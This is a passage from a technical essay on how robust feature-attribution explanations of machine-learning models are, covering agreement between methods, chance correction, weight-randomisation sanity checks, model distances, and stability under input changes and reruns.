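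Jukić and colleagues treat a swap between two features with nearly equal scores as noise. Hwang and colleagues object that people read explanations as ranked lists, so even such a swap changes what they learn. A sensible compromise is to treat features as tied if their scores differ by less than a method's variation between runs. If that variation is above 0.02 in the example, age and size of loan tie in both A and B, and the two rankings become identical.

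### How much agreement arises by chance

Two sets of *k* features drawn at random from *d* features share *k*/*d* of their members on average, because each feature in the first set has a *k*/*d* chance of being in the second. For the top 5 of 10 features, chance alone therefore produces an average overlap of 50 per cent.

| Number of features | Average overlap of two random top-five lists | Chance that they share at least four |
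|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 52% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.01% |

Krishna and colleagues used a *k* of 5 on the COMPAS data, which has seven features. Two lists of five out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. They reported somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, and interpreted the lower values as more disagreement. But random rankings would produce a similar pattern, averaging 0.71 for feature agreement, 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement, 0.14 for rank agreement and 0 for rank correlation.

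Correcting for chance makes such figures comparable. The corrected value is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A feature agreement of 0.80 and a rank agreement of 0.40 on COMPAS would both have a corrected value of 0.30.

A smaller *k* also reduces chance agreement, but nobody knows in advance how many features matter. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) therefore estimates *k*, rather than fixing it, to compare methods on a language task.

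Researchers commonly compare explanations with random ones, and Dembinsky and colleagues list this among the standard checks of whether a single explanation is meaningful. But purely random explanations are an easy standard to beat. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compares explanations of different fitted models by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional. The average was 0.75 for the real models, almost exactly 0 for a randomised control, and 0.51 and 0.54 for two other null comparisons. A similarity of 0.5 would therefore look impressive only against the randomised control.

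### A permutation test for agreement

Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, test whether agreement exceeds chance without having to assume what a random explanation looks like. They work with sound recordings of chickens, which four networks of different types classify as healthy or unhealthy. Each recording becomes a grid of time steps and sound frequencies, and Integrated Gradients scores every cell for each network. The test has five steps:

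1. For each network, keep only the highest-scoring cells. This gives four masks of marked and unmarked cells.
2. Count the cells that at least one, two, three or all four networks marked.
3. Slide each mask along the time axis by its own random amount, and move whatever runs off the end back to the start. Every mask keeps its size and pattern, but the masks no longer line up.
4. Count the cells again, repeat the shuffle many times and average the counts.
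5. For each level of agreement, divide the average shuffled count by the original count, after adding 1 to both.

The result is an estimated false discovery rate. It is near 0 when the networks agree far more than shuffled masks do, and near 1 when they agree no more than shuffled masks do.

Suppose all four networks mark the same short cough, which fills a tenth of the recording. After shuffling, the probability that all four masks cover a given time step is 0.1⁴. Before shuffling, all four masks covered 0.1 of the recording, so the rate is about 0.1⁴/0.1 = 0.1³, or 0.001. In general, the rate is ρ^(*K*−1), where ρ is the share of the recording that the sound fills and *K* is the number of masks.

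A constant ventilation hum, however, has a mask that looks the same at every time step, so sliding the mask changes nothing and the rate is 1. Madabushi and colleagues want this result because the hum has nothing to do with disease. When they tested this by adding artificial noise to every unhealthy recording, the rate stayed near 1 for 81 of 121 recordings with the noise and 19 of 139 without it. They prefer this approach to plain overlap, which would give the networks a higher score for agreeing about the hum.

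AGRI-Fidelity compares models using one explanation method, but its test would also work for explanatory robustness, which compares methods on one model. The masks would come from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME applied to one classifier and one photograph. The test would have less power with only two methods. If both mark the same tenth of the picture, the rate is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

The shuffle also needs to change from sliding heatmaps to pairing one method's heatmap for a photograph with the other method's heatmap for a different photograph. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and two methods that always highlight the centre would agree much more before sliding than after it, so they would pass. With the new pairing, such methods agree just as well after shuffling as before, so they fail.

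For the loan model, the researcher could shuffle the feature names to test whether the methods agree more than random rankings would, or swap the applicants to test whether they agree about this particular applicant. If the length of the loan is the main factor for everyone, swapping gives a rate near 1 even though both methods are right, as happened with the hum for networks that relied on it. A high rate after swapping is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the agreement is meaningless.

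### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should be small enough that unrelated explanations rarely pass by chance. With a *k* of 5, requiring at least four shared features lets through one random pair in 200 when there are 20 features, but one in ten when there are only ten.

Random sampling in LIME and KernelSHAP makes two runs of the same method on the same case differ, which sets a lower limit on the tolerance. Müller and colleagues measured this difference on a dataset of dry beans. With 125 samples per explanation, two KernelSHAP runs were 0.16 apart on average, and two LIME runs were 0.05 apart. At a tolerance of 0.1, two KernelSHAP runs would usually count as disagreeing.

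These figures also give a floor for comparing the two methods. Suppose both would settle on identical scores if they had unlimited samples, and their random errors are independent. The typical distance between them is then the square root of the average of the two squared rerun distances:

√((0.16² + 0.05²) / 2) ≈ 0.12

A tolerance below about 0.12 would fail many pairs because of sampling noise alone. Drawing more samples is better than raising the tolerance, which would also let real differences pass. With 25 samples instead of 125, the KernelSHAP runs were 0.61 apart.

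Between these limits, the tolerance should depend on what the user will do with the explanation. If a bank tells applicants only the main reason for a decision, any two explanations within the tolerance should have the same leading feature. In A, the score for the length of the loan is 0.20 higher than the score for savings. The smallest change that makes them equal lowers the first by 0.10 and raises the second by 0.10, which is a Euclidean distance of √0.02, or about 0.14. Any explanation closer to A than this therefore has the same leading feature. In general, this distance is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2.

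This gives Schuster and Boge's "contextually determined" tolerance a definite value, but one that differs from case to case. In A, age and size of loan are only 0.02 apart, so their order holds only up to a distance of 0.014. That is below the noise floor of 0.12, so if the methods were this noisy, no tolerance could test the claim that age mattered more than the size of the loan. The researcher would have to draw many more samples or drop the claim. A tolerance between 0.12 and 0.14 could still test the claim that the length of the loan came first.

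## Requiring different explanations for different models

Two explanation methods can agree within any tolerance and still provide no information about the model. For example, an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird in a photograph without running a classifier. Two edge detectors would agree closely on every photograph, whatever the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some widely used heatmap methods produce pictures strikingly similar to an edge detector's output.

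The distinctness condition (ER-2), the demand for different explanations of different cases, is meant to exclude such methods.

### Discriminant validity

Schuster and Boge take this requirement from philosophical work on biological modelling, where it is called discriminant validity, and from similar work on high-energy physics. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the term in 1959 in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*.

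Campbell and Fiske were writing about psychological testing. If a questionnaire and ratings by classmates both measure shyness, the two sets of scores should correlate. But the correlation proves little if the questionnaire's shyness scores correlate just as well with the classmates' ratings of intelligence. They therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put all the correlations in one table.

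In explanatory robustness, models take the place of traits. Suppose a researcher has one classifier that names the bird in a photograph and another that names the habitat. She explains both classifiers' predictions for 100 photographs and averages the correlations between heatmaps. The heatmaps from methods A and B depend on the classifier, while those from C and D mostly trace edges in the photograph.

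| Heatmaps compared | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods, same classifier | 0.80 and 0.75 | 0.85 and 0.84 |
| Different methods, different classifiers | 0.20 and 0.15 | 0.84 and 0.83 |
| Same method, different classifiers | 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.97 and 0.95 |

On agreement alone, C and D look slightly better than A and B. But only A and B satisfy Campbell and Fiske's rule that the correlations in the top row must be clearly higher than those in the other two rows. The top row corresponds to the agreement condition, the middle row to the distinctness condition, and the bottom row to the prior test of each method alone.

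Their rule compares the correlations with one another, so it doesn't need fixed thresholds as Schuster and Boge's inequalities do. A fixed threshold σ might fail good methods if every photograph shows a bird in the middle, because all heatmaps will then correlate to some extent. The relative rule only requires heatmaps of the same classifier to correlate more than the rest. It still depends on the choice of models, because two classifiers that rely on nearly the same features should get nearly the same heatmaps.

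### Randomising a network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of a trained model with explanations of one that had learned nothing. They started with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and made heatmaps to explain its predictions. Then they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and made the heatmaps again. They continued toward the input, in 17 stages, until every weight was random. At each stage they compared the new heatmaps with the originals by rank correlation (with and without the values' signs), by structural similarity, and by how well the edges in the heatmaps lined up.

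They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

The pictures from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed at any stage, and were almost the same for a random network as for the trained one. Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

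Plain gradients changed substantially. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that Grad-CAM passes, but their measurements support this less clearly, because its structural similarity stayed high, as it did for the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse and often largely blank, and structural similarity counts matching blank areas as agreement, so the high similarity may be an artifact of the measure.

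For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. The outline of the bird remained visible after several stages, and the rank correlation stayed high without signs, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Gradient × Input multiplies by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, both methods therefore give every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does. If 80 of the 100 pixels in a picture of a digit are black, the heatmaps for two unrelated networks will match exactly on those 80 pixels, and the digit will stand out in both.

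Adebayo and colleagues also explained why a network with random weights can produce outlines. In a network with a single convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the filter's responses near that pixel are switched on. The same responses are on throughout a patch of even colour, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of responses changes.

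In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures instead of randomising the weights, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than chance on new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Schuster and Boge write that this study found "strikingly similar" results in each case, and that this signals a violation for most saliency maps. That overstates the findings, since plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, and Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept. The study also examined each method separately, whereas the distinctness condition compares one method's explanation of the first model with another method's explanation of the second. Its results still apply to the condition, because if Guided Backpropagation returns the same heatmap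 for the trained and the random network, any method that agrees with it on the trained network also agrees with its heatmap for the random one, so the pair fails.

### Whether a random network should get a different heatmap

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures biases the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A heatmap that highlights the digit could be right for both the trained network and a random one, so similar heatmaps don't show that the method ignores the network. ImageNet photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree, since many show a single object in the middle.

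They therefore built tasks in which the two networks should get different heatmaps. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group of classes. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed this test, although it had failed an earlier test of the same kind.

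The evidence is mainly example heatmaps, which is a weakness because the dispute began with a warning against judging heatmaps by eye. Still, it makes it hard to argue that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that does not depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully run test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

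Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. The occlusion test blurs the regions that a heatmap scores highest and measures how far the network's output falls. Guided Backpropagation did badly on randomisation but clearly beat plain gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on occlusion. The same was true of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their two explanations for the gap between the tests don't depend on that interest.

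Their first explanation is that noise improves scores on the randomisation test. Structural similarity contains the covariance of the two heatmaps as a factor. For unrelated noise the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero. A method that returned new random dots each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which helps gradient methods pass.

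The second explanation is that a half-randomised network keeps much of its old behaviour:

- The lower layers are still intact when the top ones become random. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after.
- Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in ResNet-34, a network of this type, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals and the LRP heatmap barely changed.
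- Strongly active units tend to dominate even under random weights. Take two units, one ten times as active as the other. If the stronger one's contribution is positive, the weaker one's exceeds it with a probability of only about 3 per cent.

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the randomisation test only to establish whether a method responds to randomisation at all, and never to rank the methods that do. They also concede that occlusion tests are imperfect, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike the training data. Neither test can therefore establish which test's result for Guided Backpropagation is correct.

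### Revised tests and current use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the test in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and then in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their Smooth version uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Their Efficient version replaces the similarity measure with a check of whether the explanation becomes more complex when the whole network is randomised at once. This assumes that a network without learned structure should yield a more disordered heatmap. They report in the workshop paper that both versions made the test more reliable.

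The Efficient version avoids the bias towards noise, because a heatmap that was already noisy has little room to become more complex. But it measures how much the heatmap's complexity increases, not how distinct the new heatmap is from the old one. If randomisation moved a compact highlight from the bird's head to a corner of the sky, the heatmap would be completely different but no more complex.

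The original test was still in use in 2025. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in heatmaps, randomised the classifier from the top down and found that the new heatmaps correlated weakly with the originals. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Binder and colleagues' argument about noise rules out that inference, because random dots would also have produced low correlations. Schuster and Boge likewise cite the 2018 results without discussing the objections to them.

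### Measuring the distance between two models

The randomisation test has no counterpart to the model distance *D*, so it requires a different heatmap after every change to the weights, even one that hardly affects the network's behaviour. The distinctness condition is better in this respect because it applies only when *D* exceeds the threshold γ′. If *D* compares outputs, the distance between the original and altered ResNet-34 might be below γ′, and the unchanged heatmap would then not violate the condition.

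Most classifiers end with a layer that turns scores into probabilities. Schuster and Boge therefore suggest comparing models by the distance between their output distributions, and they name two measures. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same labels, with probabilities *pₖ* and *qₖ*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ*ₖ* *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*qₖ*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with *M*, the average of the two:

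JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

This example uses two small classifiers with the labels "bird" and "no bird". Classifier 1 responds to birds, and classifier 2 has learned to respond to blue sky. The table gives each classifier's probability for "bird".

| Photograph | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | KL(1 ‖ 2) | KL(2 ‖ 1) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull against blue sky | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
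| Gull against grey cloud | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.051 |
| Empty blue sky | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.758 | 1.758 | 0.368 |
| Average | | | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.140 |

For the gull against cloud, *P* is (0.8, 0.2) and *Q* is (0.5, 0.5), so KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193. Swapping the classifiers gives 0.223, so the result depends on which model comes first. KL also becomes infinite if *Q* gives a label zero probability and *P* doesn't, which can happen with a random forest. JS is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Schuster and Boge call JS a metric, but strictly only its square root is a metric.

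Both formulas compare two outputs for a single photograph. Measuring the distance between models requires averaging over many photographs, and Schuster and Boge don't specify which ones to use. The average JS over all three photographs here is 0.140, but it falls to 0.025 without the empty sky. At a threshold of 0.1, the distinctness condition would apply to these classifiers only if the empty sky is included. That photograph best reveals the difference between them, but a test set of bird photographs is unlikely to contain an empty sky.

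A large output distance doesn't guarantee that the explanations should differ either. If a programmer swaps the two labels of classifier 1, its "bird" probabilities of 0.9 become 0.1 and the distance from the original is large, but the swapped classifier depends on exactly the same pixels. Every attribution score for "bird" changes sign, so heatmaps that show only the sizes of the scores are identical before and after the swap, and correct methods would fail the distinctness condition.

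### Matching predictions with different attributions

The opposite case, in which models make the same predictions for different reasons, is harder to capture with an output-based distance. Thackshanaramana compared SHAP rankings on test cases where four tree-based models and a logistic regression all predicted the same class, and found that agreement between the rankings depended heavily on the type of model. Across the 24 datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation with the logistic regression fell to 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features.

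The disagreement also affected the features that people are most likely to read about. In 76.8 per cent of comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one. A smaller comparison added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
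| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana's explanation is that a linear model can't represent interactions. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, whatever the values of the other features. In a forest, the score for savings may also depend on the length of the loan. The explanation is plausible, and with LIME the gap was in the same direction on five datasets, though it shrank to 0.078.

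He goes further and claims that the type of model accounts for the whole effect. His main evidence is an experiment on 20 datasets in which the models being compared had identical training data. XGBoost, a program that builds boosted trees, and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. But he used default settings, under which XGBoost draws no random samples, so the second comparison was probably between two identical models. The neural networks are a better test of the claim, and they often disagreed with one another.

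SHAP uses only a model's outputs, so if two models gave the same probabilities for every possible input, SHAP with the same filling rule would give them the same scores. Despite their matching predictions, the models in the study must therefore have differed somewhere, either in the probabilities behind their shared labels or on inputs outside the test data. The study doesn't report how much they differed by JS or any similar measure.

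A constructed example shows that the problem remains even at a distance of zero. Suppose a bank records the length of each loan in months and also the number of monthly instalments, which are always equal. One model uses only the months and another only the instalments, in the same way. Both give every applicant on record the same probability, so *D* is zero when averaged over the bank's records. SHAP with marginal filling mixes values from different applicants and gives all the credit to months in the first model and to instalments in the second. It is right both times. (Conditional filling would split the credit equally in both models and hide the difference.)

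The distinctness condition doesn't apply to this pair because the distance between the models is below any threshold, so it can't detect a method that wrongly explains both models in the same way. Schuster and Boge mention extending the agreement condition to also require similar explanations for similar models. With an output-based distance, the extended condition would count against SHAP even though the models work differently. A catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, likewise notes that different architectures may learn distinct but valid rationales, so the level of agreement between their explanations doesn't always reflect explanation quality.

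### Distances based on a model's internals

Schuster and Boge allow that *D* may sometimes need to take the architecture into account. One way is to compare weights, but networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Doubling the bias and all the weights going into a hidden unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the output of a typical network, and neither does reordering the units in a layer. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would all be unaffected, as they should be. Under a distance based on weights, the two networks would nevertheless be far apart and need different explanations. Such a distance also can't be used to compare a forest with a logistic regression, which have no weights in common.

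Comparing networks' internal activations on the same photographs solves the reordering problem if the measure doesn't depend on the order of the units. But a network's early layers can compute something that its later layers don't use, and the measure would still count differences in it.

I think it is better to keep comparing outputs but include altered inputs. In the instalments example, suppose half the applicants have 12-month loans and half have 24-month loans. If the researcher combines one applicant's months with another's instalments, half of the resulting rows contain two different numbers, and the models' outputs differ on those rows. This works for any two models. However, SHAP with marginal filling calculates its scores from the same kind of rows, so the distance between the models' outputs is not independent of the explanations. The test would be more informative about a method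 such as Integrated Gradients.

Instead of using a formula, researchers can also build pairs of models that should receive different explanations. Yona and Greenfeld did this with the digits and shapes, knowing in advance which part of the picture each network needed. This tests distinctness much more cleanly than any divergence does, but the tasks are artificial, so the results give little evidence about whether two models that a bank actually uses should have different explanations.

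### Different predictions that share an explanation

Distant predictions can also have the same correct explanation, as with the two loan applicants who were both refused because they wanted a very long loan. This is more common with heatmaps, because they show where the important pixels are but not what they depict. A bird in the middle of one photograph and a truck in the middle of another should produce much the same heatmap.

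The relaxed condition (ER-2′) permits such coincidences if their probability is below λ, but that probability depends heavily on how the researcher draws the pairs. For example, a bank might refuse 250 of its 1,000 applicants, 100 of them because of the length of the loan, with only these 100 sharing an explanation. About 1 per cent of pairs drawn from all applicants would then share an explanation (0.1²), compared with about 16 per cent of pairs drawn from refused applicants (0.4²). If all pairs of applicants are more than γ apart and λ is 0.05, the same two methods pass in the first case and fail in the second, even if every explanation is correct.

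A researcher might reasonably draw pairs only from refused applicants, since they are the ones who ask for explanations. A result under the relaxed condition therefore means little unless she reports how she drew the pairs. Reporting the rate for several groups would help, as would checking by hand whether the coincidences make sense.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models when the stakes are high. She gives the best-known example of suspiciously similar explanations, a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps from the same network. One explains the score for "Siberian husky" and the other the score for "transverse flute", yet they look nearly identical. Rudin argues that a heatmap shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

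Schuster and Boge count this as a failure to give distinct explanations for distinct predictions. Their formula covers this case only if the output *y* is the particular class whose score the heatmap explains. If *y* were the network's full list of probabilities, both heatmaps would explain the same input-output pair and the condition wouldn't apply. Their suggestion to measure input and output differences separately suits this case well because the inputs are identical and only the classes differ.

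It is less certain that the heatmaps are wrong. A network's probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises the probability of "husky" must lower the probability of other labels. With only two labels, every pixel that raises "husky" lowers "flute" by the same amount, so a perfectly faithful method would produce identical heatmaps if they showed only the size of each pixel's effect and not its sign. The dog's face would be the most important region for both scores, as evidence for one and against the other. Restoring the signs would show whether this explains the similarity of Rudin's pair. If the face still counted in favour of both labels by the same amount, either the method would be failing to separate the classes or the network would be using the face as evidence of a flute.

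## Testing each method on its own

Schuster and Boge want researchers to test every relevant method on its own before comparing the methods' explanations. They warn that agreement between arbitrarily chosen methods "might still be a fluke". For example, suppose LIME and KernelSHAP each draw so few samples that the top feature they report is close to a random pick from a loan applicant's four features. The two methods will still name the same feature for about one applicant in four.

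### The two conditions

They call the prior requirement explanation method robustness (EMR). A method meets it if it explains similar cases similarly and distinct cases differently:

EMR-1: *d*′(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) < η ⇒ *d*(*X*(*zᵢ*), *X*(*zⱼ*)) < δ

EMR-2: *d*′(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) > η′ ⇒ *d*(*X*(*zᵢ*), *X*(*zⱼ*)) > δ′

The formulas need no comparison transformation because both explanations come from the same method. (Schuster and Boge write ε instead of η, but here ε already denotes the tolerance between two methods.) The global versions replace predictions with models and *d*′ with *D*. A relaxed version of EMR-2 allows a small share of distant cases to receive similar explanations.

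A method that highlights the centre of every photograph passes EMR-1 perfectly but fails EMR-2, while a method that returns new random dots each time fails EMR-1 and passes EMR-2.

Randomising a network's weights tests EMR-2, while the three tests below are closer to EMR-1. Changing the input slightly tests EMR-1 directly. Running a method twice on one prediction is the limiting case where *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* are identical. The formulas don't cover changing a method's settings, because they treat each method as one fixed procedure.

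### Small changes to the input

In the usual procedure, described in DFKI's catalogue, the researcher takes an input and finds neighbours for it, either real cases from the dataset or slightly altered copies of the input. Many versions keep only neighbours with the same predicted label, and some also require similar raw scores. The researcher then uses the same method to explain the input and each neighbour, and measures the distance between their explanations, often dividing it by the distance between the inputs.

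Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced a version that searches for the worst neighbour. For an input *x*, they estimate

*L*(*x*) = max ‖*X*(*x*) − *X*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

over all *x*′ within a distance of 0.1. A large *L* means that a small step can change the explanation a lot. In one example, a network gave two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient heatmaps looked very different. On handwritten digits, small changes affected all the methods, and LIME most of all.

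They concluded that most methods are unstable, and that model-agnostic methods, which only run the model on altered inputs, are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. Schuster and Boge report the same finding but credit it to a paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on counterfactual explanations and European data protection law. They almost certainly meant Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whose discussion section contains the finding in nearly the same words. Schuster and Boge also cite Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola elsewhere, for the idea behind EMR-1.

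Two LIME runs give different explanations even for the same input, which weakens the comparison. If the explanations are typically 0.05 apart and the neighbouring input is only 0.01 away, the ratio of the two distances is about 5 even though the change of input had no effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't separate this noise from a real response to the input, so part of LIME's poor result may come from variation between runs, which the test of repeated runs measures.

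### Medical images under noise and attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They used skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays, and trained eight networks on each set. Four were convolutional and four were transformers, a newer design. They applied eight explanation methods to the convolutional networks and two others to the transformers.

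They applied three natural corruptions to every test image: reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. They also made adversarial changes that targeted each method separately, using 100 images per method. The attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the scores of the regions that the original heatmap ranked highest. It may change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the full range and keeps only versions with the same predicted label.

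Repetto and colleagues compared the heatmaps before and after each change by Euclidean distance, by structural similarity (SSIM) and by a new measure, ρ. To calculate ρ, they average each heatmap over squares of three by three pixels, rescale it to add up to 1, and subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two results from 1. These are the averages for one convolutional network, ResNet-50, on the skin photographs:

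| Method | SSIM, attack | ρ, attack | SSIM, reduced contrast | ρ, reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a refined Grad-CAM) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, while Grad-CAM++ is robust to natural noise but not to attack. Results for transformers varied even more. Under attack, AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, had an SSIM that rounded to 1.00 for one transformer on retinal scans, while LibraGrad, the other method, had 0.28 for another transformer on skin photographs. But a high score may only mean that the attack failed to find a bad case that exists.

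The figures for ρ are less reassuring than they look, because averaging over nine pixels raises ρ even for unrelated noise. Two heatmaps of independent, normally distributed noise, with negative values set to zero as in this study, would have a ρ of about 0.9. Real heatmaps are less even, so their chance level is probably lower, but the plain gradient's ρ of 0.75 is still weak evidence of stability.

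SmoothGrad's scores are also suspiciously similar across conditions. Its SSIM for this network was 0.62 under attack and under reduced contrast, and 0.61 under JPEG compression and under speckle noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on an unchanged image would differ too. Rerunning it without any corruption would show how much of the gap between 0.62 and 1 comes from this noise.

Some of the changes in the heatmaps don't count against the methods. Speckle noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on skin photographs from 0.91 to 0.73, so the network must have changed its label for at least 18 per cent of them, and a faithful heatmap should often change with the label. Reduced contrast is a fairer test because accuracy fell only to 0.90. The attack preserves the label but puts very little weight on preserving the probability the network assigns to it, so part of the change under attack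 may correctly reflect a lower probability.

### Shifting the input and the network together

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift, which left the rest of the calculation unchanged. The second network has the same outputs and gradients on the shifted images as the first has on the originals.

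A one-pixel example shows what can go wrong. Let the first model be *f*₁ = 2*x* and the second *f*₂ = 2*x* + 2. A white pixel is encoded as 1 for the first model and 0 for the second, so both return 2. The gradient is also 2 in both cases, but Gradient × Input gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the first model and 2 × 0 = 0 for the second.

In the experiment, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, while Gradient × Input did not. Integrated Gradients gave identical heatmaps with a baseline set to the darkest value in the data, but not with a baseline of zero. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by a hand-drawn picture of a cat instead of by a constant. The cat appeared in the heatmaps from Gradient × Input and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline.

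For Integrated Gradients, the fault lies more in the choice of baseline than in the method. After the subtraction, zero means white instead of black, so the two heatmaps compare the picture with baselines of different colors. If the researcher shifts the baseline *x*′ by the same amount *m* as the picture, the difference (*x* + *m*) − (*x*′ + *m*) equals *x* − *x*′ and the heatmap stays the same, even with the cat. The objection still applies to Gradient × Input because it has no baseline to shift.

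Schuster and Boge count the experiment as a violation of EMR-1, provided that *d*′ ignores overall brightness. But the experiment compares two networks, and EMR-1 applies to the predictions of a single network. The experiment fits the local formula only because that formula doesn't include the model. A formula that did would need another condition for cases where the model and the input change together.

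### Repeated runs

DFKI notes that only methods with a random component need this test. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* doesn't need it, because its version of SHAP for logistic regression always gives the same explanation for a given model. To test a method with a random component, the researcher runs it several times on the same input and model and averages the similarity over all pairs of runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for LIME, using Spearman correlation. It keeps the superpixels fixed and redraws only the altered copies, so differences between runs come only from sampling.

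Rerunning SHAP can substantially change the explanation a person receives for the same decision. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant from the German Credit data whom a neural network rated a bad risk with high confidence. In one run, the top three factors were the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while in the next they were savings, the current account and credit history.

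The result of a rerun test depends on what the researcher redraws. For each run, Hwang and colleagues drew 100 new reference rows to fill in absent features. KernelSHAP could evaluate up to 1,024 combinations of features, enough to cover every combination in the three of their four datasets that had ten features or fewer. If they had kept the same reference rows, runs on those three datasets should have been practically identical. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) indeed found SHAP perfectly stable on two datasets, because its scores barely varied between runs.

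A method can also pass this test by estimating a different quantity. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with weighted cluster centres, SHAP's scores varied less from run to run, but they were sometimes far from the scores calculated with the full training data as the reference.

### Changed settings

To test how a method's settings affect its explanations, the researcher explains one input under several configurations and compares the results. DFKI also describes a variant in which the researcher adjusts a setting step by step until the explanations stop changing, which identifies a stable range.

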